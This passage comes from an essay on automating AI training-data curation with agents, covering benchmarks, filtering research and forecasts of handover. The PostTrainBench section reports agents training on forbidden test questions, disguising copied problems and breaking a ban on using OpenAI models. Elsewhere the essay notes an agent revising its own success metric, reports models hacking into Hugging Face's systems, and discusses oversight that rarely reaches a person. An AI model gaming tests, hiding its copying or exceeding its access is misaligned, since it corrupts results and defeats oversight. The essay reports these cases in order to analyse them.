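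Wang and colleagues also found that the average gain in ParetoRSI-Gym ranged from 0.2 to 4.3 points when the same language model was used in different harnesses. A developer therefore cannot judge a curating agent by its language model alone.

### An agent that found errors in the grading

In its VLM Data Autoresearch project, Hugging Face gave Claude Code 11,000 hours of H100 time to choose training data for a two-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. The agent could filter and reorder the company's FineVision collection, decide how often examples repeated, import outside datasets, and have another model write new annotations. Each training run took about 38 hours. A timer restarted the agent when a job finished. Each session began with no memory of earlier ones, so the agent relied on a written logbook.

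It trained 19 models, and the best raised the average over ten benchmarks from 58.8% to 62.8%. The baseline was strong, because it was the best mixture Hugging Face's researchers had found after more than 200,000 H100 hours of work. But this compares the best of 19 attempts with a single baseline run, so it has the same weakness as an agent's best-of-ten score.

The agent's most valuable discovery was a flaw in the grading of ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. For three days it could not explain why the model scored low when many of the rejected answers began with the correct letter. It tried changing the training data so that the model would give shorter answers. Then it read the grading code, which accepted "B" and "B. Explanation" but rejected a "B" followed by a blank line and an explanation.

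After Hugging Face corrected the grader, the agent's fifth model went from 4.6 points behind the baseline on this test to 1.6 points ahead. A search without access to the grading code could have kept selecting data to suit a punctuation rule. The faulty scores still had some effect even in this case, because the mixture the agent rated highest presented long answers before short ones, an order it had first tried in response to those scores.

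Hugging Face deliberately didn't tell the agent how to combine the benchmark scores into one, so the agent devised its own formula and changed it several times. It had good reasons for some of the changes. For example, it began averaging over checkpoints after noticing that, on several tests, one model's score varied between checkpoints about as much as scores varied between mixtures. But its final formula ranked the 11th model first, while Hugging Face's simple average put the fifth model first. An agent that can revise the measure of success during a search has some control over which corpus wins, even if it revises the measure honestly.

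### Tests that the agent cannot see

Curation-Bench, CurateBench and Hugging Face's project all use the same tests to guide the search and to report the result. *Exploring Autonomous Agentic Data Engineering for Model Specialization* (Luo, Ru and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by splitting the test questions. The agent sees its scores on a quarter of them, and the final result comes from the other three quarters.

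In this study by researchers at Zhejiang University and Tencent, the agent creates training data instead of searching for it. It writes a program that prompts a fixed "teacher" model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to produce questions and answers about science, programming and finance. A fixed "student" model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then trains on the results. The agent can call the teacher up to 50,000 times and revise its program up to 30 times.

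When the agents received no example questions, GPT-5.2 achieved the largest gain. Its student's score on the hidden questions rose by an average of 57.29% when the agent could revise its program, compared with 40.73% when it had only one successful attempt. These are relative gains, so a rise from 20% to about 31% correct would count as 57%. All six language models did better with revision in this setting. When the agents also received 1,000 unanswered example questions, five of the six did better with revision, and Claude 4 Sonnet achieved the best average gain, 73.26%. Feedback from training therefore helps agents produce better data, and the benefit carries over to new questions of the same kind. However, Luo and colleagues found that the agents lacked reliable ways to check the quality of the data they had generated.

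*CurateEvo* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the final tests hidden. Its agent rewrites a program that curates recordings of AI agents at work. The agent studies tasks the trained model failed, revises the program to address them, then cuts redundant material. If the new version does not improve a combined measure of performance and training cost, the system restores the old one. The method beat earlier ones by an average of 3.2 points on human-annotated recordings and 2.7 points on recordings of ordinary use. The program also builds a memory that the model consults while working, so the gain doesn't come from training data alone.

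### Agents that train on the test

Agents that are free to find their own data sometimes train on test material. The clearest record of this is *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents a base model, one target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on an H100. The rules banned training on the benchmark's test questions, and the agents' notes showed that they understood the ban.

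A language model then inspected the code and data from each run. In a later, larger round, it raised 23 flags for contamination across five of the agents tested. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest average score in the study, received 12 in 84 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came second, received none, so high scores do not require cheating. The inspecting model may have missed cases or raised false alarms.

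The violations took four forms:

- **Loading the test.** One agent trained on all 448 questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, repeated ten times.
- **Copying questions into code.** Some agents pasted test questions into their scripts and labelled them as synthetic examples. In one case Opus 4.6 also renamed the functions in copied programming problems, which made the copying harder to see.
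- **Working backwards from mistakes.** An agent looked up which test questions the model had failed and generated training examples aimed at those failures.
- **Using a contaminated dataset.** An agent downloaded a public collection that already contained problems derived from the test.

The last of these could happen even to a careful agent, since the Olmo team found complete test sets in public collections. Another case also looks partly accidental. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly used test questions from a tool-use benchmark that stores them on the Hub in a section named "train". When an agent searches for its own sources, everything it downloads needs a contamination check, because contamination can happen even by accident.

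A check for matching text would catch the first kind of violation and probably most of the second. It would not catch the third, because examples written to target particular mistakes may share no wording with the test. Targeting mistakes is also close to what developers want from a curating agent, since DataSmith and CurateEvo both study a model's failures to decide what data to add. It is a violation only when the failures come from the questions that will later decide the score. Hidden tests guard against this better than text matching does.

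Rank and colleagues gave flagged runs the untrained model's score, so that agents gained nothing by cheating. They also recorded a breach unrelated to test questions. An agent noted that it was not allowed to use OpenAI's models to generate data, but did so anyway after several hours of failed training. By then, the restriction was probably no longer in the text the agent could see.

### Who decides what

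In all seven systems, the agent designs and carries out the procedure. These are the third and fourth of the five decisions used earlier to grade FineWeb, and the systems differ on the other three.

| System | Who sets the goal? | Who sets the candidate pool? | Who accepts the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curation-Bench | People | People | A program keeps the best score |
| CurateEvo | People | People | A program keeps the version with the best score |
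| Hugging Face's project | People chose the tests, and the agent decided how to combine them | People, with extra datasets imported by the agent | The agent, after which people compared the runs by their own average |
| ParetoRSI-Gym | People | The agent, within the Hub | A program, by score |
| Luo and colleagues' study | People | The agent, through a fixed teacher model | A program, by score |
| DataSmith | People | The agent, from the internet and generated text | The agent, by score |
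| PostTrainBench | People | The agent, from the internet | The agent, subject to a check for cheating |

Agents have taken over more of the choice of candidate data than of any other decision in the loop. People still set the goal in almost every case. Acceptance now mostly means choosing the option with the highest score, but that option may be worse in ways that nobody measured. Kang and colleagues recommend treating an agent's dataset as a candidate that people or programs must still review for bias, safety and licensing.

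### What fine-tuning results leave open

Fine-tuning can raise scores without teaching a model much. In PostTrainBench, the base models averaged 7.5% when they answered test questions directly. With a few worked examples in the prompt and no training, they averaged 18.1%. The best agent's training raised the average to 23.2%, far below the 51.1% of the official instruction-tuned versions. Showing the model what an answer should look like could account for about two thirds of the agent's apparent gain. A pretraining corpus has to supply the knowledge itself, and these experiments provide little evidence about whether an agent can choose text that does this.

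Searching for good data is also much easier in fine-tuning. In Curation-Bench, every attempt trains the actual seven-billion-parameter model on the full 10,000 examples. A pretraining agent would have to rely on small proxies, which introduce errors. Narrow goals are also less of a problem in fine-tuning, because the model keeps much of what it already knows. Even so, the ParetoRSI-Gym agents made the model worse at mathematics. If a curating agent neglected a subject throughout pretraining, the model might never learn it.

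One of Kang and colleagues' experiments pretrained a small version of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, starting from random parameters. The agent chose training data from 8.77 million image-caption pairs, and the model's score was its average over 38 tasks. Trained on all the pairs, the model scored 0.134. The best standard filter, which keeps the 30% of pairs whose image and caption match most closely according to an existing model, raised the score to 0.147. The agent's selection raised it to 0.166.

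This improvement over the alternatives is larger than the one Weco AI's agent achieved on ClimbMix, probably in part because the pools differ. A simple filter already helped on this pool, whereas every established method Weco AI tested on ClimbMix did worse than random sampling. The agent here could also test every selection on the model it was meant for, because a complete trial took about four hours on one H100. It would lose that advantage with a large language model.

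## Deciding how much to discard as models grow

Most of the selection methods described so far are based on the assumption that a model learns more when the worst text is removed. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) argue that this is true only while compute is limited, and that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If they are right, some of the work that developers now hand to models will eventually not be worth doing. Their experiments support the claim for small samples of the web. For the whole web, they estimate that reaching the point where filtering no longer helps would take about 2,000 times as much compute as the largest training runs.

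### The best loss a corpus allows

Comparisons of corpora usually fix the amount of training. Mohri and colleagues let it vary, and ask how good a model each corpus could produce at any cost:

L*(D) = min_{M,N} ℓ( A(D, M, N) )

Here D is the corpus, A the training procedure, M the number of parameters, N the number of training steps and ℓ the finished model's loss on held-out text. In practice, the researchers trained larger models for longer until the loss stopped improving or they ran out of compute. Training this long requires repeating a small corpus, and each full pass over it is called an epoch.

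They drew 670 million tokens at random from a 240-trillion-token pool of Common Crawl text from before 2023. They then made five smaller corpora from this sample using filters from the DCLM project.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Documents with at least two uses of common English words such as "the" | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Documents without too many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
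| English | Documents that a classifier rates as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Documents that pass the three filters above and several similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | What remains of RefinedWeb after deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

The models were scored by their average loss on three collections of fairly clean text, including FineWeb-Edu. At 15 million parameters, the model trained on the unfiltered sample was still behind after 100 billion tokens, and seemed unlikely ever to overtake the models trained with the first four filters. At 330 million parameters, the unfiltered model overtook all five filtered models after enough training. At one billion, it did so sooner and reached the lowest loss of all, 3.37. Much of the held-out text was English, yet the English filter would have removed most of the unfiltered sample.

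DCLM-Baseline was at a disadvantage in this test because 2.1% of the sample is only about 14 million tokens. Mohri and colleagues therefore increased it to 100 million tokens, more than RefinedWeb had, but it still performed worse than the unfiltered sample.

### Adding shuffled and random text

They also added two kinds of deliberately bad text: random strings of words from an invented vocabulary, and new web documents with each document's words shuffled. Both kinds raised the loss of the 15-million-parameter model. At 330 million parameters, most of the mixtures with shuffled documents overtook the original sample after about 11 billion training tokens. The exception contained eight times as much shuffled text as normal text, and it was still improving when training stopped. Random strings generally made the larger models slightly worse, though the gap shrank as the models grew.

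Shuffled text can help because it still shows which words occur together. A scrambled page about France, for example, probably contains "Paris". But training on shuffled text also made the model worse at predicting the first word of a document, where nothing yet indicates whether the rest will be in order.

To explain why size matters, Mohri and colleagues analyse a much simpler model, a linear one that has to learn several unrelated tasks. If it has room for r independent patterns, the error that more training cannot remove, apart from random noise, is

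σ²_{r+1} + σ²_{r+2} + … + σ²_ρ

where each σ is the strength of one pattern, in descending order, and ρ is the number of patterns. Suppose that useful text contributes patterns of strength 3 and 1, and junk contributes one of strength 2. A model with room for two patterns learns the 3 and the 2 and misses a useful one. A model with room for three learns everything, so the junk does no harm. However, the proof assumes that the tasks have entirely separate inputs, so the model can always tell junk from useful text. Real web pages offer no such guarantee.

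### The distance to 10³⁰ operations

The unfiltered text needs far more training to outperform RefinedWeb on larger samples. With a one-billion-parameter model, it did so after about one epoch on the 670-million-token sample, three epochs on two billion tokens and ten on ten billion. The sample grew 15-fold, while the number of training tokens needed grew about 150-fold. An 80-million-parameter model never reached the crossing point on the largest sample, but bigger models reached it in fewer epochs.

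Mohri and colleagues extended this pattern to the full 240 trillion tokens twice, once assuming 600 training tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepSeek used for its V4 model, and once assuming four epochs. The crossing point was near 10³⁰ floating-point operations (FLOP) in both cases. Since training takes about six operations per parameter per token, the first assumption implies roughly 17 trillion parameters and 42 epochs, and the second implies roughly 170 trillion parameters and four epochs.

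The extrapolation covers a 24,000-fold increase in pool size, and both versions rely on the same small experiments. Some of the crossing points in those experiments were projections from runs that ended too early. Mohri and colleagues made the comparison only with RefinedWeb, so the threshold could differ for stricter filters. The full pool also contains many copies of the same page, while a small random sample contains few. In Olmo 3's crawl, deduplication removed about three quarters of the documents that had passed the first filters. Four epochs over an unfiltered web would therefore show the model some pages far more than four times. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge this difference in duplication but do not expect it to change their conclusion.

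They put the largest pretraining runs at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, citing xAI's Grok 4 from 2025. The remaining distance is

10³⁰ / (5 × 10²⁶) = 2,000

If training compute grew fivefold every year, the 2,000-fold gap would close in log 2,000 / log 5 ≈ 4.7 years, around 2030. Growth may well be slower. Mohri and colleagues also cite David Owen of the research organisation Epoch AI, who forecasts runs of 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. That would be a 200-fold increase in about five years, or nearly threefold a year, and at that rate the gap would take about seven years to close. Cost is the main reason for doubt, because even if a dollar bought ten times as much computing by then, a run 2,000 times larger would cost 200 times as much. Developers may also prefer to use extra compute for later stages of training or for serving users.

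### How much to keep at smaller budgets

Until then, the best share to keep depends on the budget. Mizrahi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, ranked the documents in Nemotron-CC by their similarity to benchmark questions and trained models on different shares of them. Keeping the top 3% worked best below 10²¹ FLOP, the top 10% at around 10²² and the top 30% beyond 10²³. They summarise the trend as

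F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

where F is the percentage of tokens to keep and C is the training compute in FLOP. Ten times as much compute therefore raises the share to keep by a factor of about 1.8.

Taken literally, the formula puts the best share of the corpus to keep at 100% by about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than Grok 4 used, but this does not mean that frontier developers should already have stopped filtering. Nemotron-CC is already deduplicated and lightly filtered, so a developer who keeps all 6.3 trillion tokens has still discarded most of the raw web. Mizrahi and colleagues also warn that another curve might fit better near 100%. And the trend applies when developers choose the most efficient model size for each compute budget. When model size stayed fixed and only the training got longer, which is closer to how many developers work, the best share rose much more slowly.

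Their analysis assumes that text is plentiful. In reality, a strict filter may leave so little that the developer has to repeat it. Up to about four epochs do little harm, according to earlier work that *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises, but the benefit then falls quickly. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, model this by assuming that a document containing information I has taught the model I × (1 − e^(−λT)) after T readings, where λ sets how quickly the benefit runs out. (Their full formula also adjusts for the length of training.)

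Suppose that λ is 0.5, a good page contains 10 units of information and a poor page contains 1. A model learns 3.9 units from its first reading of the good page, 0.53 from the fifth and 0.32 from the sixth. It learns 0.39 from its first reading of the poor page, so after five readings of the good page, the poor page is the better use of compute. More compute allows more readings, which strengthens the case for adding poorer text.

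Liu and colleagues still found strong selection worthwhile at moderate model sizes. They fitted their formula to 27 small training runs and used it to choose a mixture for a 2.5-billion-parameter model. The mixture drew half its tokens from the top 5% of documents and 49% from the next 15%, and it beat the four preset mixtures they compared it with. If the training set was as large as the source, as in their standard set-up, the top 5% appeared about ten times. The case for strong selection is stronger still at smaller budgets. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a 2.7-billion-parameter German model, reports that text rejected by a quality classifier gave the worst results.

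In direct comparisons, whether a strict filter beats a larger corpus depends on how much repetition the filter forces. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, found that ten epochs of DCLM-Baseline beat one epoch of RefinedWeb, which is ten times larger. They had to increase weight decay, a setting that discourages memorisation by shrinking the parameters. They also concede that the result could reverse if text became much scarcer than compute.

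*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Mohri and colleagues' argument and tests a more extreme choice. At a fixed budget, models with 80 million active parameters did better with one epoch of unfiltered text than with 32 epochs of the filtered dataset DCLM-Baseline. Jha and colleagues think a moderate filter with moderate repetition would probably beat both. The result supports Mohri and colleagues' claim that filtering can be too strict, but not their claim that no filtering is best.

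Jha and colleagues' main experiments concern mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and are now common among large models. Ordinary "dense" models could be trained on text repeated about eight times with little harm, but mixture-of-experts models began to perform worse at four repetitions. Mohri and colleagues tested only dense models, and it is hard to predict which way switching to mixture-of-experts models would move their threshold. Repetition hurts a small, filtered corpus first, which favours keeping more text, but their 10³⁰ estimate also depends on repeating the unfiltered pool. Model size raises the same problem, since Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) found in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that larger dense models overfit faster on repeated text.

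### What a quality classifier removes

The Apple study *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, first released in October 2025, helps to explain why discarded text might be useful. Developers often assume that a quality classifier finds web pages that resemble its reference set of good text. An ideal classifier of this kind actually gives document x the score

s(x) = p_good(x) / ( p_good(x) + p_pool(x) )

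where the two terms are the document's probability under the reference set and under the pool. If a page has probabilities of 4 and 4 (in some small unit), its score is 0.5. A page with probabilities of 2 and 0.5 scores 0.8, although it is less typical of the reference set. The classifier prefers the second page because it is so unlike the rest of the web.

The researchers trained 350-million-parameter models on progressively smaller selections. Scores on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose. But with most reference sets, the loss on the reference set fell at first and then rose, and in some cases it ended higher than without filtering. To find out why, the researchers divided one reference set into ten bands by classifier score. Strict filtering improved predictions on the highest band and made them much worse on the lowest, so the classifier was in effect discarding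 part of the good text.

In one experiment, researchers used a classifier to build a large reference corpus, then trained a second classifier on that corpus and used it to filter the pool again. A model trained on the second classifier's top 1% scored 53.8%, compared with 50.1% for a model trained directly on the reference corpus. The researchers conclude that filters are mainly useful for removing bad text at scale, and that developers should not try to isolate a tiny subset of the best text.

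The study also exposes a weakness in Mohri and colleagues' evidence. They measure loss on held-out text, but a filter can make that loss worse while raising benchmark scores. They found roughly the same trends on three easy benchmarks, but those results were much noisier, so their evidence is stronger for predicting text than for answering questions. Benchmark gains can also be narrow. When Mizrahi and colleagues selected text to match ten benchmarks, their model came first on those ten but only third on a different set, behind one trained on text chosen by an ordinary quality classifier.

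### What no fixed filter can settle

In principle, the best possible filter does at least as well as no filter, because a filter can keep everything. Mohri and colleagues' claim can therefore only be about existing filters, and they tested five fixed ones. They did not test learned scores, weighting documents differently, or ordering the documents. A learned scorer could give poor text a low weight instead of discarding it, although DataRater's small gain on already filtered text suggests that the benefit may be modest. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) describes another approach, which is to search the lower-rated parts of a crawl for documents worth recovering.

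The argument also doesn't cover rewriting, which supplies better text instead of removing worse text. Mohri and colleagues suggest that if poor text contains useful information, adding synthetic text may only raise the amount of compute needed for unfiltered text to do better. They add that synthetic text may simply be better if poor text helps mainly by preventing overfitting.

They also accept that some text does harm at any scale. A model that reads often enough that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn it, because nothing about the sentence marks it as junk. In a simplified model of prediction, they calculate how much a filter reduces the error on such a question:

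gain = −log( p + (1 − p) r )

Here p is the share of relevant text that gives the right answer, and r is the fraction of wrong text the filter keeps divided by the fraction of right text it keeps. When r is 0.5, the gain is only 0.05 if 90% of the text is right, but 0.29 if half of it is. A filter with an r of 2 keeps wrong text at twice the rate of right text, which makes the error worse in both cases.

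Mohri and colleagues believe that the web is mostly in the first situation. They had GPT-5 mini check pages containing rare keywords from questions in four MMLU subjects. Medical genetics had the lowest ratio of supporting to contradicting pages, with an average of 2.80 pages supporting the correct answer and 0.23 contradicting it. However, textbook facts with rare keywords are an easy case, and the ratio could be much worse for popular medical myths or deliberately planted falsehoods. A filter for these would have to judge whether a claim is true, which a classifier trained to recognise good writing does not do. Developers also remove some accurate text for safety, and extra compute doesn't weaken that reason for filtering.

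## Forecasting how much of the work will pass to models

Mohri and colleagues argue that developers should stop filtering the web once compute is plentiful. Even if they do, they will still have to find, rewrite and order text. A single date for "fully autonomous" curation would be a poor forecast of how much of this work they will leave to models, because full autonomy requires models to make all five of the decisions used earlier to grade FineWeb: setting the goal, setting the candidate pool, designing the procedure, carrying it out and accepting the result. Models already carry out most of the procedure and do some of the design. People still set the goals and approve the corpora for large pretraining runs, as far as published accounts show.

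### What developers already leave to models

Reflection, a company that publishes its models' parameters, describes its methods in unusual detail in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam has 501 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active at a time, and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Its web text came from a pool of 245 billion pages, far too many for people to judge one by one.

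Reflection's researchers, like the FineWeb-Edu team before them, defined quality in a prompt, had a strong language model label several hundred thousand pages and trained a small classifier on the labels. On a small hand-picked test, the language model's labels agreed with human labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). In trials on English web text, ranking pages with the classifier was about 1.35 times as compute-efficient as ranking them with DCLM's classifier.

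Reflection has also automated part of the design. Before the classifier runs, simple rules remove 63% of the deduplicated text. A program generates candidate rules, each with one or two conditions on measured features of a page, and ranks them by efficiency:

e(F) = (q_keep − q) / r

Here q is the average quality score of the text before filtering, q_keep is the average of what the filter F keeps, and r is the share of tokens it removes. The scores come from a language model that rates a sample of pages from 0 to 4. Suppose the average before filtering is 2.0. A rule that removes 20% of the text and raises the average to 2.2 has an efficiency of 1.0. A rule that removes 5% and raises it to 2.08 has an efficiency of 1.6, and ranks higher because it wastes less text.

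Next, a reviewer reads some of the pages that the leading rules would remove and some that they would keep. The reviewer may then adjust a threshold or choose a lower-ranked rule. Reflection does not say whether the reviewer is a person or an agent, so it is unclear how much of this decision has already passed to models.

Two of the team's choices show what handing the design over completely to models would involve. The team noticed that a widely used set of web filters, at its usual settings, would have removed 80% to 88% of the technical web text that ended up in the corpus, or about 1.8 trillion tokens. It therefore separated mathematics, code and science pages from the rest and gave each group its own rules. The team also ran trials to decide how much English web text to keep. The best choice rose from the top three of 20 quality bands at the smallest scale to the top six at the largest.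 Because the final run was much longer than any trial, the team kept nine, whereas an agent that simply followed its scores might have stopped at six.

Models also write a growing share of the pretraining text. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA used one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models to rephrase web pages that NVIDIA's classifiers had rated just below the top level, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. For the larger NVIDIA model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), filtered and synthetic web text together make up about 49% of the data in the first phase of training and 38% in the second. NVIDIA's team still chose the sources and their proportions.

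Benchmarks also influenced the goal. The team generated new questions modelled on the training sections of public tests. In a trial, adding them raised the score on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, from 30.8 to 41.9 but barely changed the average for mathematics.

Developers schedule the order of the text in advance, although models supply the scores. NVIDIA switched from a varied mixture to a higher-quality one after about 15 trillion of Nemotron 3 Ultra's 20 trillion tokens. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes applying scoring models as the text loaded and tightening the cutoff in later phases, first to the top 50% by educational score and then to the top 35%. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar scheme with a separate threshold for each subject. After the first stage, that scheme scores text on difficulty as well as quality.

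Loops in which a model's test results determine its next training data exist mainly outside general pretraining. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes one for a model specialised in semiconductors. Its developers map the field as a tree of topics, test the model, and collect or generate more text for the topics where it is weak.

DeepSeek has handed more of the work to models, but for the tasks it uses after pretraining. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a pipeline for producing programming exercises. One agent checks whether a public software project can run and be tested automatically, then designs an exercise around it. Another sets up the files and tests. Several more attempt the exercise, and a separate agent inspects both the exercise and the attempts for errors and loopholes. If the exercise fails inspection, a repair agent corrects it and sends it back. Agents therefore design and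 accept or reject each exercise, within a pipeline that people designed. DeepSeek calls the model's ability to construct its own training tasks "far from perfect".

The company gives less detail about pretraining text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) mentions filters that remove mass-produced and templated pages from a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens, but describes the rest of the pipeline in general terms. The filters are meant to reduce the risk of model collapse, in which models deteriorate by learning from other models' output.

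Meng and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the loop in which agents improve models still largely excluded data. These accounts mostly support that view, but they come from developers that publish their models' parameters. Anthropic and OpenAI could be further along, given how much of their other research they report automating.

### How fast companies are automating AI research

The most specific figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, which reports an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models perform. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which Epoch AI devised and which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, a model does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic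 calls "leads", a model completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. In terms of the five decisions, AL4 roughly means that a model designs and carries out the procedure while people set the goal and check the result. At AL5, the model would also find the problem and put the solution into use without human involvement, which comes close to making all five decisions.

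Two readings, 1% and 26%, cannot show the shape of a trend. If the share kept growing by 25 percentage points every six months, it would reach 51% in February 2027, but if it followed an S-shaped logistic curve through both readings, it would reach about 92% by then. The measurement is also uncertain. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other work records, and used its own models to rate them. The company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

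Anthropic's earlier evidence drew stronger criticism from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the section's conclusion. It considered a survey of how staff used the models weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. It also objected that the argument did not account for the possibility that research could accelerate greatly before it is fully automated. Similarly, in data curation, agents could change what goes into a corpus long before they make every decision about it.

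OpenAI has a more ambitious target. CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that the company announced an automated "research intern" in September, which it defines as a system that performs well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Elon Musk said in March 2026 that xAI could fully automate the improvement of its models by the end of the year, and no later than 2027. These are companies' statements about their own plans, and OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

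In the same article, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, suggests slower progress. He points out that researchers have used each generation of models to help build the next for years, and says that attempts to have models train and improve other models have brought minor gains but no big creative leaps. AutoData's tiny gain over random sampling fits his description.

Public tests are of limited help in choosing between these views. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Models' success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to close to the maximum fifteen months later. This is good evidence that an agent can carry out a curation procedure someone else has specified, but weaker evidence that it can choose a good one. Anthropic also argues that public benchmarks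 cannot show how much AI is speeding up development inside companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, concludes more broadly that existing evidence is insufficient to forecast the automation of AI research, and that most of that evidence depends on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

The index and the targets concern AI research as a whole, so a forecast for data curation has to account for how curation differs from other AI research. An agent can write most of the work as code and get a numerical score for it, which makes the work easier to hand over. But a score that predicts what a large model will learn takes a lot of compute to obtain, and a mistake can go unnoticed until after training.

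### What will speed the handover

One reason to expect a quick handover is that a modern corpus involves many small design jobs. Nemotron 3 Ultra's mixture has 19 high-level categories, and NVIDIA lists 15 new datasets for law alone. For one of these datasets, a language model had to find particular types of clause in contracts. It performed poorly on seven types, so the team went back to a labelling handbook and wrote longer instructions for those types.

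An agent could probably do that job now by writing an instruction, testing it on contracts that lawyers had already labelled, and revising it, without training a model. The work also seems worth doing. When NVIDIA added the legal datasets to 100 billion tokens of further training for a smaller model, that model's average score on LegalBench, a collection of legal tests, rose from 64.6 to 74.7.

Cost is another reason. Reflection pretrained Beam on 6,144 processors in under four weeks, which comes to about four million processor-hours. AutoData's 200-step search took about 133 hours on an older type of processor. A developer could run a hundred searches of that size for less than 1% of Beam's processor-hours, and even a small improvement to the corpus would repay them. DatologyAI expects the cost of compute to "far outpace the cost of thinking", which would strengthen the case for spending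 more on agents before each training run. (The company has a commercial interest in this prediction.)

Developers may not need stronger language models to hand over the work. In DatologyAI's tests, GLM 5.2 running in DataSmith chose better fine-tuning data than Opus 5 running in Claude Code for all three base models, although Opus 5 was the strongest and most expensive model in the comparison. Developers can improve an agent's tools and records much faster than they can train a new model.

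Finally, developers have a strong incentive to automate data work. DeepSeek attributes essentially all of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's gains in post-training to better data and practice environments, and says its training methods at that stage were standard. If competitors find the same, they will put more effort into this automation.

### What will slow it

Experiments on very small models are often uninformative. Reflection tests every proposed change to its data on a series of models, and has found little signal in those with fewer than 0.5 billion active parameters. AutoData used proxy models with 125 million. Its lead over random sampling at that size was worth perhaps 1% or 2% of compute, judging by how much the next larger model improved. Reflection would have dismissed that lead as noise, as it does any change in compute efficiency below 5%.

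Larger proxies soon become expensive. Beam saw about 1,000 tokens for each active parameter. Suppose that an agent ran AutoData's 800 trials with half a billion active parameters and the same ratio of tokens to parameters. At six operations per parameter per token, the search and Beam's pretraining would take

search: 800 × 6 × (0.5 × 10⁹) × (5.1 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations

Beam: 6 × (23.4 × 10⁹) × (23.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

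The search would therefore use more than a third as much compute as the final run. With a tenth as many tokens per trial, it would use about 4% as much, but short trials may favour different data than longer ones. An agent will have to choose its experiments carefully, and Kang and colleagues found that current agents are weak at this.

A small trial can also mislead because it repeats too little of its data. Beam trained on its code about 2.3 times on average. A proxy trained on a thousandth as many tokens, drawn from the whole collection, would rarely repeat a file, so a strict filter would look better than it is. Reflection corrects for this by shrinking the available data in proportion to the trial, which keeps the number of repetitions about the same. Without this correction, an agent that searches for the best trial score could recommend too small a corpus.

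Mistakes in a pretraining corpus are hard to undo. While preparing Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA added web pages translated into English and kept those that its quality classifiers rated highly. After training had begun, the team discovered that some high-scoring pages were uninformative, including advertisements and everyday conversations, which it could not have detected from the scores alone. A developer can repeat a bad fine-tuning run in hours, but repeating a pretraining run like Beam's would take weeks and millions of processor-hours. That is a good reason to keep a person in charge of approving the corpus, especially since some agents have trained models on test questions despite clear instructions not to.

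Human approval limits how much time automation can save. Anthropic has already met this problem in programming, where, according to The Decoder, human review of code has become the new bottleneck. Amdahl's law describes the effect. If models take over a share p of the work and do it s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ( (1 − p) + p/s )

If models do 80% of the work on a corpus, and do it 20 times faster than people, the whole job is only about 4.2 times faster. However fast the models become, the job cannot be more than 5 times faster while people take the same time over the remaining 20%. Developers will therefore feel pressure to shorten the human review.

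Developers may keep human approval but have people look only at exceptions. Mint reports that Anthropic's offline monitoring system flags about 100,000 records of agents' activity each week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a person. With a similar system for a pretraining corpus, a person would still formally approve the data but would see almost none of the text.

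Letting agents find their own sources carries a different risk, because they need access to the internet. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training after discovering that its models had hacked into Hugging Face's systems. A data-finding agent could work from a list of approved sites or a stored crawl, but people would then still be deciding which sources it could choose from. Copyright and privacy law give them another reason to keep making that decision, since a company remains responsible for the text it collects even when an agent chooses it. Reflection, for example, removes code with restrictive licences before filtering the code for quality.

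### A forecast for each decision

The table gives the author's judgements. A decision counts as having passed to models when models make it routinely for at least one leading developer's main pretraining runs, and people intervene only in exceptional cases. Each date range has perhaps a 60% chance of being right. For every range, the author assumes there will be no years-long halt to this kind of work, whether developers choose it or new laws require it.

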